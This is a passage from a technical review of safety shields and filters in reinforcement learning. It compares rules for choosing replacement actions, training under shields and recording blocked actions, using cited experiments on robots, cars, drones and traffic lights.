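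The replacement action "stay" gives the highest reward but also causes the most interventions, because the robot remains in cells 2 and 3, where the shield blocks every proposal. With "left", the robot sometimes returns to cell 1, the only cell where the shield accepts "right".

### The cruise-control experiment

Brorholt and colleagues found the same conflict in a larger model, in which a car has to follow another as closely as possible without crashing. Each car can accelerate, keep its speed or decelerate. They trained a policy without a shield for 12,000 episodes, or simulated runs, with a penalty of 10 for safety violations. They then added the shield and compared choosing replacement actions at random with three other rules, using 4,000 further episodes for post-optimisation. The comparison also included an agent trained under the shield from the start.

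| Controller | Cost | Change in cost | Interventions | Change in interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniform random replacement | 11,371 | – | 13.50 | – |
| fewest interventions | 11,791 | +3.7% | 11.43 | −15.3% |
| lowest cost | 10,768 | −5.3% | 17.43 | +29.1% |
| agent's preference (highest Q-value) | 11,493 | +1.1% | 14.55 | +7.8% |
| agent trained under the shield | 6,912 | −39.2% | not applicable | – |

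The paper lists the change in cost for the agent's preference as −1.1%, but 11,493 is 1.1% more than 11,371. Every other percentage in the table agrees with the figures beside it, so the minus sign is probably a misprint. The costs suggest that following the agent's preference was slightly worse than choosing at random. This may be because the agent learned its Q-values without the shield, like the robot that planned a shortcut it could not take. The difference is also small enough to be noise, and the table doesn't show how much the results varied between repetitions.

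Optimising the replacements for cost saved 603 units compared with random choice. Training under the shield saved 4,459, more than seven times as much.

The table has no separate count of safety violations. Every rule picks only actions the shield allows, but the shield came from sampled simulations and may have gaps. The lowest-cost controller also relied on the shield 29% more often than the random one, and a count of violations for each rule would have shown whether this made it less safe.

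### Why the gain was small

Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define a quantity that helps explain the result. They call it recovery regret, and it measures how much return a system loses by executing a fixed fallback instead of the best available action:

$$\text{recovery regret} = \mathbb{E}_s\bigl[\,B(s)\,\bigl(V^*(s) - Q^*(s,\psi(s))\bigr)\bigr].$$

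Here $\psi(s)$ is the replacement action in state $s$, and $B(s)$ is 1 if the shield blocks the policy in that state and 0 otherwise. $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected return from $s$, and $Q^*(s,\psi(s))$ is the expected return from executing the replacement and acting optimally afterwards. The average gives more weight to states that the shielded system visits more often.

A better rule can therefore help only where $B(s)$ is 1. In the cruise-control model, this happened about 13.5 times per run with random replacements. On some of those occasions, the shield may have allowed only one action. When the controlled car is standing still, for example, the shield forces it to reverse in some states and lets it either reverse or stay still in others. At all other steps the policy's proposal goes through unchanged, including the proposals that bring the car to a point where the shield has to act.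 A good replacement improves the car's position at that moment, but the policy can immediately steer it back to a point where the shield has to act again.

This also explains why a lower cost can bring more interventions. The lowest-cost replacements keep the car close to the one in front, where the unchanged policy is likely to propose another unsafe action. Dropping back avoids some of these interventions but widens the gap, which increases the cost. So a rise in interventions after tuning does not by itself mean that the controller has become worse. Krasowski and colleagues found that fewer interventions often went together with higher reward, but their policies were learning throughout and could adapt to the shield.

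An engineer may still want to avoid interventions, for instance because sudden corrections wear out the brakes or disturb passengers. The simplest way is to add a penalty for each intervention to the cost. In the cruise-control results, the lowest-cost rule saves 603 units of cost compared with random choice but adds 3.93 interventions, so it is better only if the penalty is below about 153 units. The fewest-interventions rule beats random choice only if the penalty is above about 203 units. Between these two values, random choice beats both rules, because each performs too poorly on the measure it doesn't optimise. Optimising directly for the combined cost should do at least as well as random choice at any penalty, provided the optimiser finds the best rule.

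The experiment covers only one model and one training penalty, so it does not establish how large the gain usually is. It does show that cost and interventions can move in opposite directions, and that choosing replacements well can matter far less than training under the shield. With only three actions, the shield never had more than two replacements to choose from. The gain could be larger in a system with many safe alternatives or an especially poor existing fallback.

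Krasowski and colleagues concluded that the importance of the replacement rule was unclear, especially for complex tasks. They report that Ceusters and colleagues got better performance in energy management from a fixed fallback than from random safe actions. In Krasowski and colleagues' own benchmark, a fixed fallback combined with a penalty for unsafe proposals was among the best methods, but they thought random sampling might still do better. These comparisons involved policies that were still learning, so they do not show how a new rule would affect a finished policy.

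### Shields that trade performance against interference

A shield can also improve performance by altering actions that are already safe. Avni, Bloem and colleagues (2019), in *Run-Time Optimization for Learned Controllers Through Quantitative Games*, built such shields for traffic lights. A poor command usually does little harm there, so the shield has to balance the benefit of each alteration against the drawbacks of interfering.

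They model this as a game. The state of a junction is the number of cars waiting in each of the four directions, up to a cap. At each step the controller chooses which road gets the green light, the shield keeps or changes that command, and new cars arrive at random. A behaviour score $B$ penalises the shield for poor traffic flow, such as a difference between the numbers of cars waiting on the two roads. An interference score $I$ gives it a penalty of 1 for every command it alters. Both scores are averages over an endless run, and designers can make the penalties depend on earlier steps, for example by setting a higher penalty for a second alteration in a row.

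A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets the balance. The optimal shield $S$ minimises the weighted cost against the controller $C$ that makes it as high as possible:

$$\min_S\ \max_C\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\lambda I + (1-\lambda)B\bigr].$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$, the penalty is 0.4 for each alteration and 0.6 per step for each car of imbalance. An alteration therefore offsets its penalty if it reduces the imbalance by a total of at least two-thirds of a car, whether in one step or over several. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the total reduction would have to be at least nine cars.

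Avni and colleagues prove that an optimal shield exists that needs only the current states of the model and the two scores. The shield can therefore be stored as a lookup table. The table for their junctions had 2,592 entries and took up about 60 kilobytes, compared with about 3 megabytes for the learned controller. Computing it took minutes, although their algorithm's worst-case running time is exponential.

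The guarantee is an upper limit on the weighted cost. It holds for every controller because the calculation assumes the worst one, so an engineer can retrain the controller without recomputing the shield. But the limit applies to a simplified model of the junction, and Avni and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee performance on real roads. The limit also applies to the weighted sum, so traffic flow can be poor if interference is low enough to compensate.

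A limit on a long-run average also does not guarantee safety. Ten collisions in an endless run don't change the average, because ten divided by a growing number of steps approaches zero. To get both kinds of guarantee, a designer can first compute an absolute shield and then remove from the game every move it blocks. The induction from the previous section then applies.

Avni and colleagues tested their shields in a traffic simulator, on controllers trained by deep Q-learning, and measured the total waiting time of all cars. When traffic resembled that used in training, the shields altered fewer than 10% of commands for most values of $\lambda$. At low values, where alterations carried only a small penalty, the shield interfered more, and waiting times rose because its simple model led to worse decisions than the controller's own. The shield improved on the controller at $\lambda = 0.4$ and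 never intervened above 0.5.

The shield helped more when traffic differed from the training traffic. For a rush hour on the north–south road, Avni and colleagues penalised the shield more for queues on that road, and waiting times fell for most values of $\lambda$ below 0.7. This required the designers to know which road would be busy. Avni and colleagues also took controllers trained with different shares of through traffic, from 65% to 90%, and tested them on traffic with other shares. Adding the same shield consistently reduced waiting times and made the controllers perform more alike, so the choice of training data mattered less.

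In another test, a badly trained controller got stuck about halfway through the simulation and left the main road on red. The shield restored traffic flow by altering only 20 commands. It intervened because the penalty for the growing queue came to exceed the penalty for changing the command, although nobody had designed it to guarantee that every road eventually gets a green light.

The same method can add a feature to a finished controller. Avni and colleagues built a shield that gave priority to buses by using a penalty based on their positions in the queues. At low values of $\lambda$, buses waited less and traffic as a whole waited longer. An operator could therefore set the degree of priority by changing $\lambda$, without retraining the controller.

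Treating the controller as an opponent is pessimistic, since both it and the shield are normally meant to keep traffic flowing. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) instead starts from assumptions about how the controller behaves, then updates them and estimates the transition probabilities while the system runs. In its traffic experiments, a highway accident sent cars onto smaller roads, which caused a jam under the unshielded controller, while the shielded controller kept traffic moving.

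### Choosing replacements by looking ahead

Computing a rule for every state in advance can be expensive, and the result may be out of date if the environment changes. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* describes a shield that works out replacements during operation, using only nearby states. It builds on Dyna-Q, an algorithm that updates Q-values from both real experience and simulated steps in a model of the environment. At each time step the shield does the following:

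1. It checks whether the policy would stay safe over a prediction horizon set by a number $N$. If so, it executes the proposed action.
2. Otherwise, it copies the Q-values for all states that the system can reach within $N+1$ steps.
3. It repeatedly picks a state within $N$ steps and an action there, replaces the action with a safe one if necessary, and simulates the result.
4. After each simulated step, it updates the copied Q-values.
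5. It executes the action with the highest updated value, apart from an occasional random choice. If the selected action is unsafe, a fallback replaces it.

If the simulated step from state $s$ gives reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the update in step 4 is

$$Q_W(s,a) \leftarrow Q_W(s,a) + \alpha\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_W(s',a') - Q_W(s,a)\bigr],$$

where $Q_W$ is the copy and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The action $a$ is the one before replacement, while $r$ and $s'$ come from the safe action that the shield would execute. An unsafe action therefore receives the value of what would really happen under the shield. This corrects the problem with the highest-Q rule, at least within the horizon. The original Q-values stay as they were, so a temporary obstacle does not permanently change the policy.

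This shield can intervene before the policy proposes an unsafe action, because it also reacts to unsafe actions that the policy would take later within the horizon. Every executed action passes the safety check in step 5, so safety depends on the model used for that check but not on the accuracy of the Q-values or predictions.

The local values come close to the best achievable under the shield if the environment does not change, the model is complete, the horizon covers every reachable state and the shield simulates enough steps. With a shorter horizon, the robot can go round in circles. Its occasional random choices help it escape eventually, but they also cause some detours.

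The experiments used small grid worlds that changed after training. In one, new obstacles blocked the learned route. The unshielded policy ran into them, and a shield with a fixed fallback of "stop" kept the robot safe but stationary for ever. With $N=0$, the new shield corrected values only in the current cell. The robot was still moving in a loop after 30 steps, probably because the neighbouring cells kept their old values, which pointed back towards the blocked route. With $N=1$, the robot found a way round.

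In the other world, a gate that had been open in training stayed closed until the third time step. The results below are averages over six starting cells in each world. A path ratio of 1 means the robot took the fewest possible steps, and a dash means it never reached the goal.

| Method | Path ratio, new obstacles | Path ratio, closed gate | Seconds per step, new obstacles | Seconds per step, closed gate |
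|---|---|---|---|---|
| retrained Dyna-Q | 1.000 | 1.354 | 0.718 | 0.729 |
| shield with "stop" as fallback | – | 1.000 | – | 0.747 |
| predictive shield, $N=0$ | – | 1.073 | – | 0.862 |
| predictive shield, $N=1$ | 1.062 | 1.058 | 1.150 | 0.936 |
| predictive shield, $N=2$ | 1.046 | 1.050 | 1.764 | 0.965 |

Most of the benefit came from looking one step beyond the current cell. Among the new obstacles, increasing $N$ from 1 to 2 shortened paths by about 1.5% but increased the computing time per step by 53%. The retrained policy did well among these obstacles but took long detours around the gate, because it had learned to treat the gate as closed.

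The simple fallback gave the best result at the gate only because the gate opened soon. If the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later, going round would have been better than waiting. In the world with new obstacles, the same fallback kept the robot safe but prevented it from ever reaching the goal. An absolute shield does not rule out this kind of failure, so an engineer who chooses a fixed fallback should test whether the system can still finish its task.

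The method has so far worked only in small, discrete environments, and moving obstacles make looking ahead much harder. If an obstacle can move one cell per step in any direction, then by the third predicted step it could be in any of up to 25 cells, which is more than half of either grid. A shield with a hard guarantee would have to avoid all of those cells.

Banerjee and colleagues use a similar idea for continuous states and actions. When their shield blocks a proposal, a planner searches for a sequence of $n$ steps that maximises

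$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i r_i + \gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n).$$

The sum counts the rewards during the plan, and the Q-value estimates those after it. A fallback must still be able to bring the system to a safe stop from every state in the plan. The shield executes the first action of the plan, or the fallback if the planner finds none. A car that would otherwise brake in front of an obstacle can therefore steer round it. Banerjee and colleagues prove that recovery regret is bounded and falls exponentially as $n$ grows, but so does the speed of planning.

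On 13 benchmark tasks, the planner-based method needed the shield 76% less often than a version with a fixed fallback and achieved 29% higher returns. These gains are much larger than the 5.3% in the cruise-control experiment, but they do not come from better replacements alone. The policy trained with the planner active, received a penalty whenever it triggered the shield, and learned from the planner's actions, so the actions it proposed also changed.

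## Training the policy further with the shield on

Unlike a better replacement rule, further training with the shield on can change what the system does at every step, including those that lead up to an intervention. An absolute shield keeps the system safe throughout this training, so the remaining question is how good the policy can become.

### Why a policy trained without the shield can fail under it

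A policy trained without a shield may rely on states that the shield blocks. Suppose a robot earns 100 points for reaching a charging station and loses 1 point per step. A short route of 10 steps runs along a ledge, and a long route of 16 steps avoids it. The robot rarely falls, so without a shield it learns the short route, which earns 90 points. An engineer then adds a shield that blocks the step onto the ledge and makes the robot step back instead. The policy keeps walking the robot forward, the shield keeps making it step back, and the robot never reaches the station, although the long route is safe and would earn 84 points. No rule for choosing the replacement action helps if the policy heads back to the ledge from every state that a replacement can lead to. Training with the shield on can help, because the robot then learns from experience that the short route is a dead end.

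*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) describes the same conflict for a learned shield. The task policy proposes actions along a trajectory that enters an unsafe region, and the shield keeps braking. Adding safety information to the method was crucial for stable convergence to a safe policy.

Control engineers call the resulting back-and-forth "chattering". Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured its effect on a small drone. The drone had to follow a figure-eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so a policy that tracked it exactly would repeatedly trigger the filter. In simulation, a policy trained without the filter scored 222.1 out of 250 with the filter off and 200.2 with it on. A policy trained with the filter scored 214.1, and its motor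 commands changed less than half as sharply. On a real drone, where the maximum was 375, the policy trained without the filter scored 263.5 and the one trained with it scored 316.1.

A penalty for leaving the permitted area closed most of this gap. Policies trained without the filter but with a suitable penalty scored 210.3 in simulation and 311.7 on the real drone once the filter was on. So adding a shield late does little harm to performance if the policy already respects most of the constraints. The filter also doesn't account for all of the remaining difference, because the policies trained with it were penalised for corrections and started every training run from a state that the filter could handle.

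### Five control problems with the shield on during or after training

Brorholt and colleagues compared early and late shielding on five problems:

| Problem | Safety requirement | What the controller should minimise |
|---|---|---|
| random walk | cross a finishing line before a deadline | the cost of moves, which are either slow and cheap or fast and expensive |
| bouncing ball | keep the ball bouncing | the number of hits |
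| cruise control | avoid hitting the car in front | the distance to that car |
| voltage converter | keep the output within 0.5 volts of 15 volts | voltage error plus the number of switches |
| oil pump | keep the oil volume between two limits | the volume of stored oil |

The researchers trained unshielded agents with penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 for safety violations, and tested them both without a shield and with one added after training. They compared these agents with others trained under the shield from the start. They repeated training and evaluation ten times for each setting, with 1,000 simulated runs per evaluation. The penalties applied only during training and did not count towards the final cost.

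Across the five problems, unshielded agents with low penalties generally had the lowest costs, but they violated the safety requirements. Shielded agents generally did better when they had trained with the shield than when they received it later. In the earlier cruise-control table, for example, their cost was 39% lower. Brorholt and colleagues explain that an agent trained without the shield may have learned an unsafe strategy that conflicts with the shield, which makes each intervention more damaging.

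For the bouncing ball, training under the shield also produced a visibly simpler strategy and converged faster, because the agent did not have to learn what to do in unsafe states. The agent had a choice only in states where both hitting and not hitting the ball were safe.

These results support switching the shield on before training starts. They don't show how well an agent trained without the shield would do after further training with it on, because the policies that were shielded late weren't trained any further.

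### Treating the shield as part of the environment

Oh and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, training with a shield produces a policy that performs as well as the best safe policy. They treat the shield as part of the environment. The policy proposes an action and receives the resulting state and reward, and it does not need to know whether the shield changed the action.

As before, let $W$ be the safe region and $A(s)$ the set of actions that the most permissive shield allows in state $s$. In symbols, the perfect filter mentioned earlier is a function $\phi$ from proposed to executed actions, with two properties for every $s$ in $W$:

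$$\phi(s,a) \in A(s) \text{ for every action } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \text{ for every } a \in A(s).$$

The filtered MDP has the same actions as the original one, but its states are only those in $W$. Its transition probabilities and rewards are those of the executed action:

$$P_\phi(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s,\phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r(s,\phi(s,a)).$$

The theorem makes three claims about learning in this filtered MDP:

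1. **Safe learning.** Whatever sequence of policies the learning algorithm produces, the system stays in $W$.
2. **Convergence.** An algorithm that provably converges on ordinary MDPs with discounting and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
3. **Optimality.** Suppose a policy's return in the filtered MDP is within $\delta$ of the best possible from every state. If it runs behind the same filter, its return is also within $\delta$ of the best that any policy can achieve without ever leaving $W$.

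The induction given earlier for absolute shields proves the first claim. The second holds because the filter never changes, so the filtered MDP is an ordinary MDP with fixed probabilities and bounded rewards. Könighofer and colleagues also point out that, for shields in general, convergence carries over as long as the shield's corrections and restrictions stay fixed.

To prove the third claim, let $V(s)$ be the best return achievable from state $s$ in the filtered MDP. It satisfies

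$$V(s) = \max_{a}\Bigl[r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\phi(s,a))\,V(s')\Bigr].$$

As $a$ runs through all the actions, $\phi(s,a)$ runs through exactly the allowed ones. It never leaves $A(s)$, by the first property of the filter, and it reaches every action in $A(s)$, by the second. The equation is therefore the same as

$$V(s) = \max_{b \in A(s)}\Bigl[r(s,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,b)\,V(s')\Bigr],$$

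which describes the best safe policy in the original MDP. The discount factor is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, so this equation has only one solution, and the best returns in the two problems are equal. The learned policy also earns the same return in both descriptions, since the executed actions are the same.

In cell 2 of the corridor, for example, the policy can propose "left", "stay" or "right". If the filter replaces "right" with "stay", the filtered MDP has two names for the same action, and the duplicate cannot change the highest action value in that cell.

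The proof places no condition on which allowed action replaces a blocked one. Any fixed replacement rule, even a random one, gives the same best attainable return, because an average over allowed actions is never better than the best of them. The rule still matters for a finished policy, as in the previous section, and may affect how fast a policy learns. The safety claim covers the highest-Q rule, but the convergence claim does not, because the rule's replacements change while the Q-values are still changing.

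### What the theorem assumes and leaves out

The strongest assumption is that a perfect filter exists and stays the same throughout training and deployment. If a shield is safe but blocks more than necessary, the same proof holds with a smaller set of allowed actions. Training can then reach the best policy that the shield permits, which may be much worse than the best safe policy.

The earlier conditions for an absolute shield, such as starting in the safe region, also apply, and the environment must not change over time. The theorem does not cover shields that accept a small probability of failure.

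The convergence claim relies entirely on existing proofs. Oh and colleagues list standard table-based Q-learning and some actor–critic methods, which learn a policy and a value estimate together, as having such proofs. The conditions of those proofs, such as trying every relevant action often enough, must still hold with the shield on. Many controllers use large neural networks for which no such proof exists, so their training may stop at a mediocre policy with or without a shield.

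Oh and colleagues also leave the speed of learning to future work. The theorem is about the limit of training, and an engineer with a fixed budget may stop well before reaching it.

### Tests with approximate and exact filters

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated environments. In the Goal task, a small two-wheeled robot had to reach a target without touching a wall or any of four pillars. In the Circle task, it had to drive as fast as possible along a circle without crossing the surrounding walls. They ran each method with five random seeds.

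Two filters used the same learned fallback policy, meant to keep the robot safe. The value-based filter relied on a learned estimate of whether the system was still safe. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and accepted the action only if the robot could come to a safe stop. Requiring a safe stop makes the rollout-based filter provably valid, even though the fallback policy was learned.

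The baselines were CPO, an algorithm that limits the expected number of violations, and SAC, a common learning algorithm, with each run ending at the first violation. The filtered policies were also trained with SAC. The main comparison allowed 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

The rollout-based filter had no violations in either task. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than both baselines. On Goal, the two filtered policies and plain SAC reached similar returns, and CPO caught up only after much longer training. On Circle, the policy trained with the rollout-based filter reached clearly higher returns than all the others, including CPO after extra training.

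The result on Circle probably arose because the other policies had not found the best behaviour. A filter only removes options, so it cannot raise the best attainable return. High speed along the circle brings the robot close to the walls, so an unfiltered learner loses many runs to violations, while the filtered learner spends its time on useful driving. On Goal, the shortest path is often free of obstacles, and filtering made less difference to the speed of learning.

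The violation counts cover only the training of the task policy. Training the fallback took another two million simulated steps, more than 13 times the number allotted to either task. The filter can be reused for other tasks with the same robot and hazards, but someone who needs only one policy has to count all those steps toward it. The experiment also didn't include a policy that was trained without a filter and given one afterwards, so it doesn't measure the benefit of using the filter during training rather than only after it.

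*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison, including on one task where the true optimum could be calculated. In that task, a cart on a line must stay within a distance of 1 from the centre and can accelerate or brake at a rate of at most 1. The reward is highest at a distance of 2, outside the limit, so the best safe policy keeps the cart as close to the edge as it can. The results below come from three training runs per method, and returns closer to zero are better.

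| Controller | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| calculated optimum | −219.37 | 100% |
| trained through an exact filter | −219.40 | 100% |
| trained through a learned filter | −220.64 | 100% |
| learned filter, but policy not trained through it | −230.45 | 97.5% |
| trained through a filter based on a cruder model | −241.39 | 99.95% |

Training through the exact filter came within 0.03 points of the optimum, as the theorem predicts. A policy that had not trained through the filter lost about ten points and was less safe. Safety could drop because the filter was learned. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the policy's frequent unsafe proposals filled the training data and made it harder to learn a good filter.

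In a Circle task similar to the one above, the difference was larger. Policies trained through the filter had an average return of 19.20, compared with 8.96 for the others, whose returns also varied much more between training runs. Zhang and colleagues then froze the finished filter and trained new policies through it. These scored 18.46 on Circle and −221.09 with the cart, nearly as good as the policies that had trained while the filter was still being learned. An engineer can therefore keep a good filter and replace the policy behind it. But Zhang and colleagues state explicitly that the theorem does not guarantee that a learned filter is safe or that it preserves the best return.

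### What an over-cautious shield costs

The corridor shows how much excess caution can reduce return. Under the most permissive shield, the robot can earn an average of 2.5 per step with the same reward as before and a draught that pushes it one cell in half of all steps.

Suppose an engineer wants an extra margin and marks cell 3 as forbidden too. The shield then allows "left" and "stay" in cell 1 and only "left" in cell 2. Whatever the policy does, the robot spends half its time in each of the two cells:

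$$\text{best average under the cautious shield} = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 2 = 1.5.$$

The margin reduces the best attainable return by 40%, and further training cannot recover the loss. If the reward had been higher towards the left, the same margin would not have reduced the return at all. The loss depends on whether the best safe policy has to visit states that the shield closes off.

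A model that overestimates the danger can do even more damage. If the engineer assumed that the draught could push the robot two cells from anywhere, then in the model even a robot at the wall could drift to cell 3, then to cell 4, then into the pit. No cell would count as safe, so there would be no shield, although the real corridor has three safe cells.

The filter in the last row of the cart results has a similar problem. It treats the cart as if it could change speed instantly, and limits the speed to a fixed multiple of the distance to the edge. From the centre, a cart moving at a speed of 1.41 can just stop in time. A multiple of 0.5 limits the speed there to 0.5, which is much stricter than necessary and lowered the return by 10% compared with the exact filter. Raising the multiple to 3 improved the return to −187.46, but the cart left the permitted zone in every run because it could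 not brake fast enough.

Other reported losses come from the safety requirement itself. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone that could hit buildings and had a 5% chance at each step of being blown off course. They used shields that allowed a risk of 0%, 3% or 5% over the next 20 steps. The zero-risk shield forced the drone to take the long way round a building and led to a lower final reward than the other two, which allowed a path between buildings. Even a perfect shield can cause such a loss, because the shorter path carries some risk, so a designer who finds the loss too high has to reconsider the requirement.

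In Zhang and colleagues' study, the effect of filtering a humanoid robot's controller varied widely between tasks. When the robot had to walk without entering protected areas, the filtered controller kept 97% of the unfiltered return and raised the share of safe runs from 80.4% to 99.95%. When the robot was pushed at the start of each run, the share of safe runs rose from 21.5% to 85.5%, but the return fell by 35%. The filtered robot often gave up its balance and fell away from the protected area, whereas the reward favoured staying upright and walking.

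### How shielding affects the speed of learning

A policy can also score badly because training under the shield hasn't finished. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a restrictive shield may keep an agent from exploring thoroughly, and that experience of unsafe states can help it understand its task. Yet in their drone experiment, agents learned faster with the 3% and 5% shields than with no shield. Those shields ruled out the worst routes and left most of the useful ones open.

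Training with a safety filter can take fewer steps but more computing time. In the simulated drone experiments of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, training with the filter and safe starting states reached 80% of its final return in about a tenth of the steps that standard training needed. It passed a score of 200 with 2.5 times fewer steps. But each step with the full method took about five times as long, because the filter solves an optimisation problem at every step. At these rates, reaching 200 would take about twice as much computing time as without the filter. For the real-drone experiments, they used a slower and more detailed simulator, where filtering added only about 14% to the time per step. The filter is therefore most attractive when the environment is slow or expensive to run, as with a physical robot.

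Some comparisons also give shielded learners an advantage that has little to do with the shield. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tried to replicate earlier studies and found that almost all the reported improvements disappeared under equal conditions. Some studies had given only the safe learner easier starting states, or had made the ordinary learner practise recovering from crashes that no real system could recover from. Similarly, in the drone experiments, only the filtered method used the filter to choose safe starting states, and unfiltered runs continued after a violation.

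Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, with ten random seeds for each combination of settings. PPO, which learns only from the current policy's actions, benefited more from training with a shield than SAC, which can also reuse older data. A shield cannot correct a reward that encourages the wrong behaviour, and the researchers concluded that a well-designed reward was essential for success.

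### Competing robots trained with their safety filter

An opponent can exploit a robot's caution as well as its mistakes. *Turning Safety into Competence* (September 2026) studied this in a game between two four-legged robots on a 5.2 by 3 metre field. Each robot tried to reach the other's end first, and lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision.

The paper extends the theorem of Oh and colleagues to such games. Two policies are in equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing policy alone. Suppose two policies are in equilibrium when both players use perfect filters. If one player could gain by switching to a different safe policy, the filter would leave that policy's actions unchanged, so the switch would also bring a gain in the filtered game, which contradicts the equilibrium. Filtering therefore creates no weakness that a safe opponent could exploit.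 The theorem does not cover opponents that take unsafe actions, or filters that are only approximately correct.

The researchers first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then kept this filter on while training the game policies and during the matches. They compared this method with four other training methods, with and without the same filter added at deployment. Except in the first row, the table gives the figures before and after adding the filter. The second game had a defender and an attacker, which had to reach a line within a time limit.

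| Training method | Win rate, race | Win rate, attack and defence | Safe runs, race | Safe runs, attack and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| filter on during training and matches | 76.5% | 77.5% | 90.0% | 87.9% |
| run ends at a violation | 56.0% → 51.3% | 68.1% → 46.0% | 84.2% → 87.6% | 69.7% → 69.1% |
| fixed penalty for violations | 52.8% → 53.5% | 51.4% → 41.6% | 75.9% → 89.2% | 68.9% → 76.6% |
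| limit on expected violations | 37.6% → 40.5% | 22.3% → 30.6% | 65.3% → 84.3% | 46.9% → 71.4% |
| adaptive penalty for violations | 37.2% → 44.6% | 63.0% → 49.5% | 69.1% → 91.5% | 67.6% → 75.7% |

In the race, adding the filter late made every method safer and changed win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. In the game with an attacker and a defender, it lowered the win rates of three of the four methods by between 10 and 22 percentage points. The researchers explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter intervened often and made them play worse. Policies trained with the filter had learned tactics that worked within its limits, including feints and sudden turns.

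Even the policies trained with the filter broke a safety rule in 10% to 12% of runs. Exploitability was also measured only against a pool of test opponents. In the race, the strongest of these won 11 percentage points more games than it lost against the filtered policy, compared with 54 to 75 points against the other methods. An opponent trained specifically to beat the filtered policy might do better.

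The researchers also tested the robots against a human, with ten trials in each role. The robot trained with the filter succeeded in seven trials in each role, while the best alternative succeeded in five as attacker and six as defender. These differences are small for ten trials. The alternatives also ran without a filter, so the trials can't show whether any advantage came from training with the filter or just from having one.

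### Continuing from a trained policy or starting afresh

An engineer who already has a trained policy can continue training it with the shield on or start again from scratch. None of these studies compares the two directly. Brorholt and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and *Turning Safety into Competence* compare policies trained under a shield with policies that were shielded only after training and not trained further. Hamilton and colleagues left retraining finished policies to future work.

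The closest evidence comes from *SLowRL* (Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues, 2026). They took walking and jumping policies for a four-legged robot, trained in one simulator, and continued training them in a second simulator and on a real robot. If the robot was about to tilt too far, a learned recovery policy took over and brought it back to a stable stance. This safety filter gives no absolute guarantee. They also froze the original policy and trained only a small correction to it, with about 99% fewer adjustable parameters.

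| Continued training | Failures while trotting | Failures while jumping |
|---|---|---|
| whole policy, no filter | 14.25 | 69.0 |
| whole policy, with filter | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| small correction, with filter | 0.0 | 2.0 |

These are averages over four training runs. For jumping, when the whole policy was trained with the filter on, the text of the paper gives 27 failures instead of 17.5. The filter prevented many failures, and limiting the size of the changes prevented most of the rest. Training the small correction also took 46.5% less time than standard training of the whole policy. Every version started from the same kind of trained policy, so the experiment shows that continued training can work, but not that it beats training from scratch.

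*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) found that agents whose shield was introduced gradually on a schedule earned more reward over their first 100 training episodes than agents without such a schedule. That shield was itself learned, so the schedule may have helped only because the shield was unreliable at first. The result is weak evidence about an accurate shield or a finished policy.

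In theory, an algorithm that is certain to converge reaches the same result from any starting point, but the starting point can affect how long it takes. A shield only removes options, so it cannot raise the best return from any state. Accurate Q-values from unshielded training are therefore never too low for an allowed action, though they may be too high. These overestimates are useful. In the ledge example, the short route starts with the higher value, and each failed attempt lowers it until the long route's value is higher and the robot tries that route instead. A new learner would have to discover both routes.

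Algorithms that adjust the probabilities of actions directly may have more trouble. A policy that gives the short route nearly all the probability will seldom try the long one, and it learns little about where else to go from failing repeatedly at the ledge. The engineer may have to make it explore more, for example by adding randomness to its actions. This extra exploration is safe under an absolute shield, so the engineer can train the old policy further and a new one from scratch, both for the same number of steps, and keep the better one.

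## What the learner should be told when its action is replaced

A learning algorithm improves a policy from records of single steps, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state. When a post-shield replaces an action during training, the step has both a proposed action and an executed one. The engineer has to decide which to record, which reward to attach to it, and whether to subtract a penalty for the intervention. These choices cannot break an absolute safety guarantee, but a poor choice can slow or stop learning.

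Pre-shielding with a finite list of actions avoids the problem, because the shield has nothing to replace.

### Ways to record a replaced action

Suppose the corridor robot proposes "right" in cell 2 and the shield executes "left" instead. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways of recording such a step:

| Method | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| proposed action | "right" | the reward earned |
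| proposed action with penalty | "right" | the reward earned minus a penalty |
| executed action | "left" | the reward earned |
| both | "left", and "right" in a second record | the reward earned for "left", and the same minus a penalty for "right" |

With every method, the reward earned and the next state are those that followed the executed action.

Alshiekh and colleagues always update the estimate for the executed action, and they consider two possible rewards for the blocked proposal. The first is a negative reward, which lets the learner find out that an action is unsafe without causing an accident, though the final policy may still propose unsafe actions. The second is the same reward as the executed action, which gives the policy no reason to avoid the blocked one. In cell 2, "right" and "left" end up with the same Q-value. A policy that ranks its actions can then keep ranking unsafe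 ones first indefinitely, which does no harm as long as the shield stays on.

Their experiments did not clearly favour one option. In the grid world described earlier, punished learners settled on a suboptimal path, even when they ranked three actions. In a smaller grid world with bombs, a punished learner that ranked three actions reached the maximum reward.

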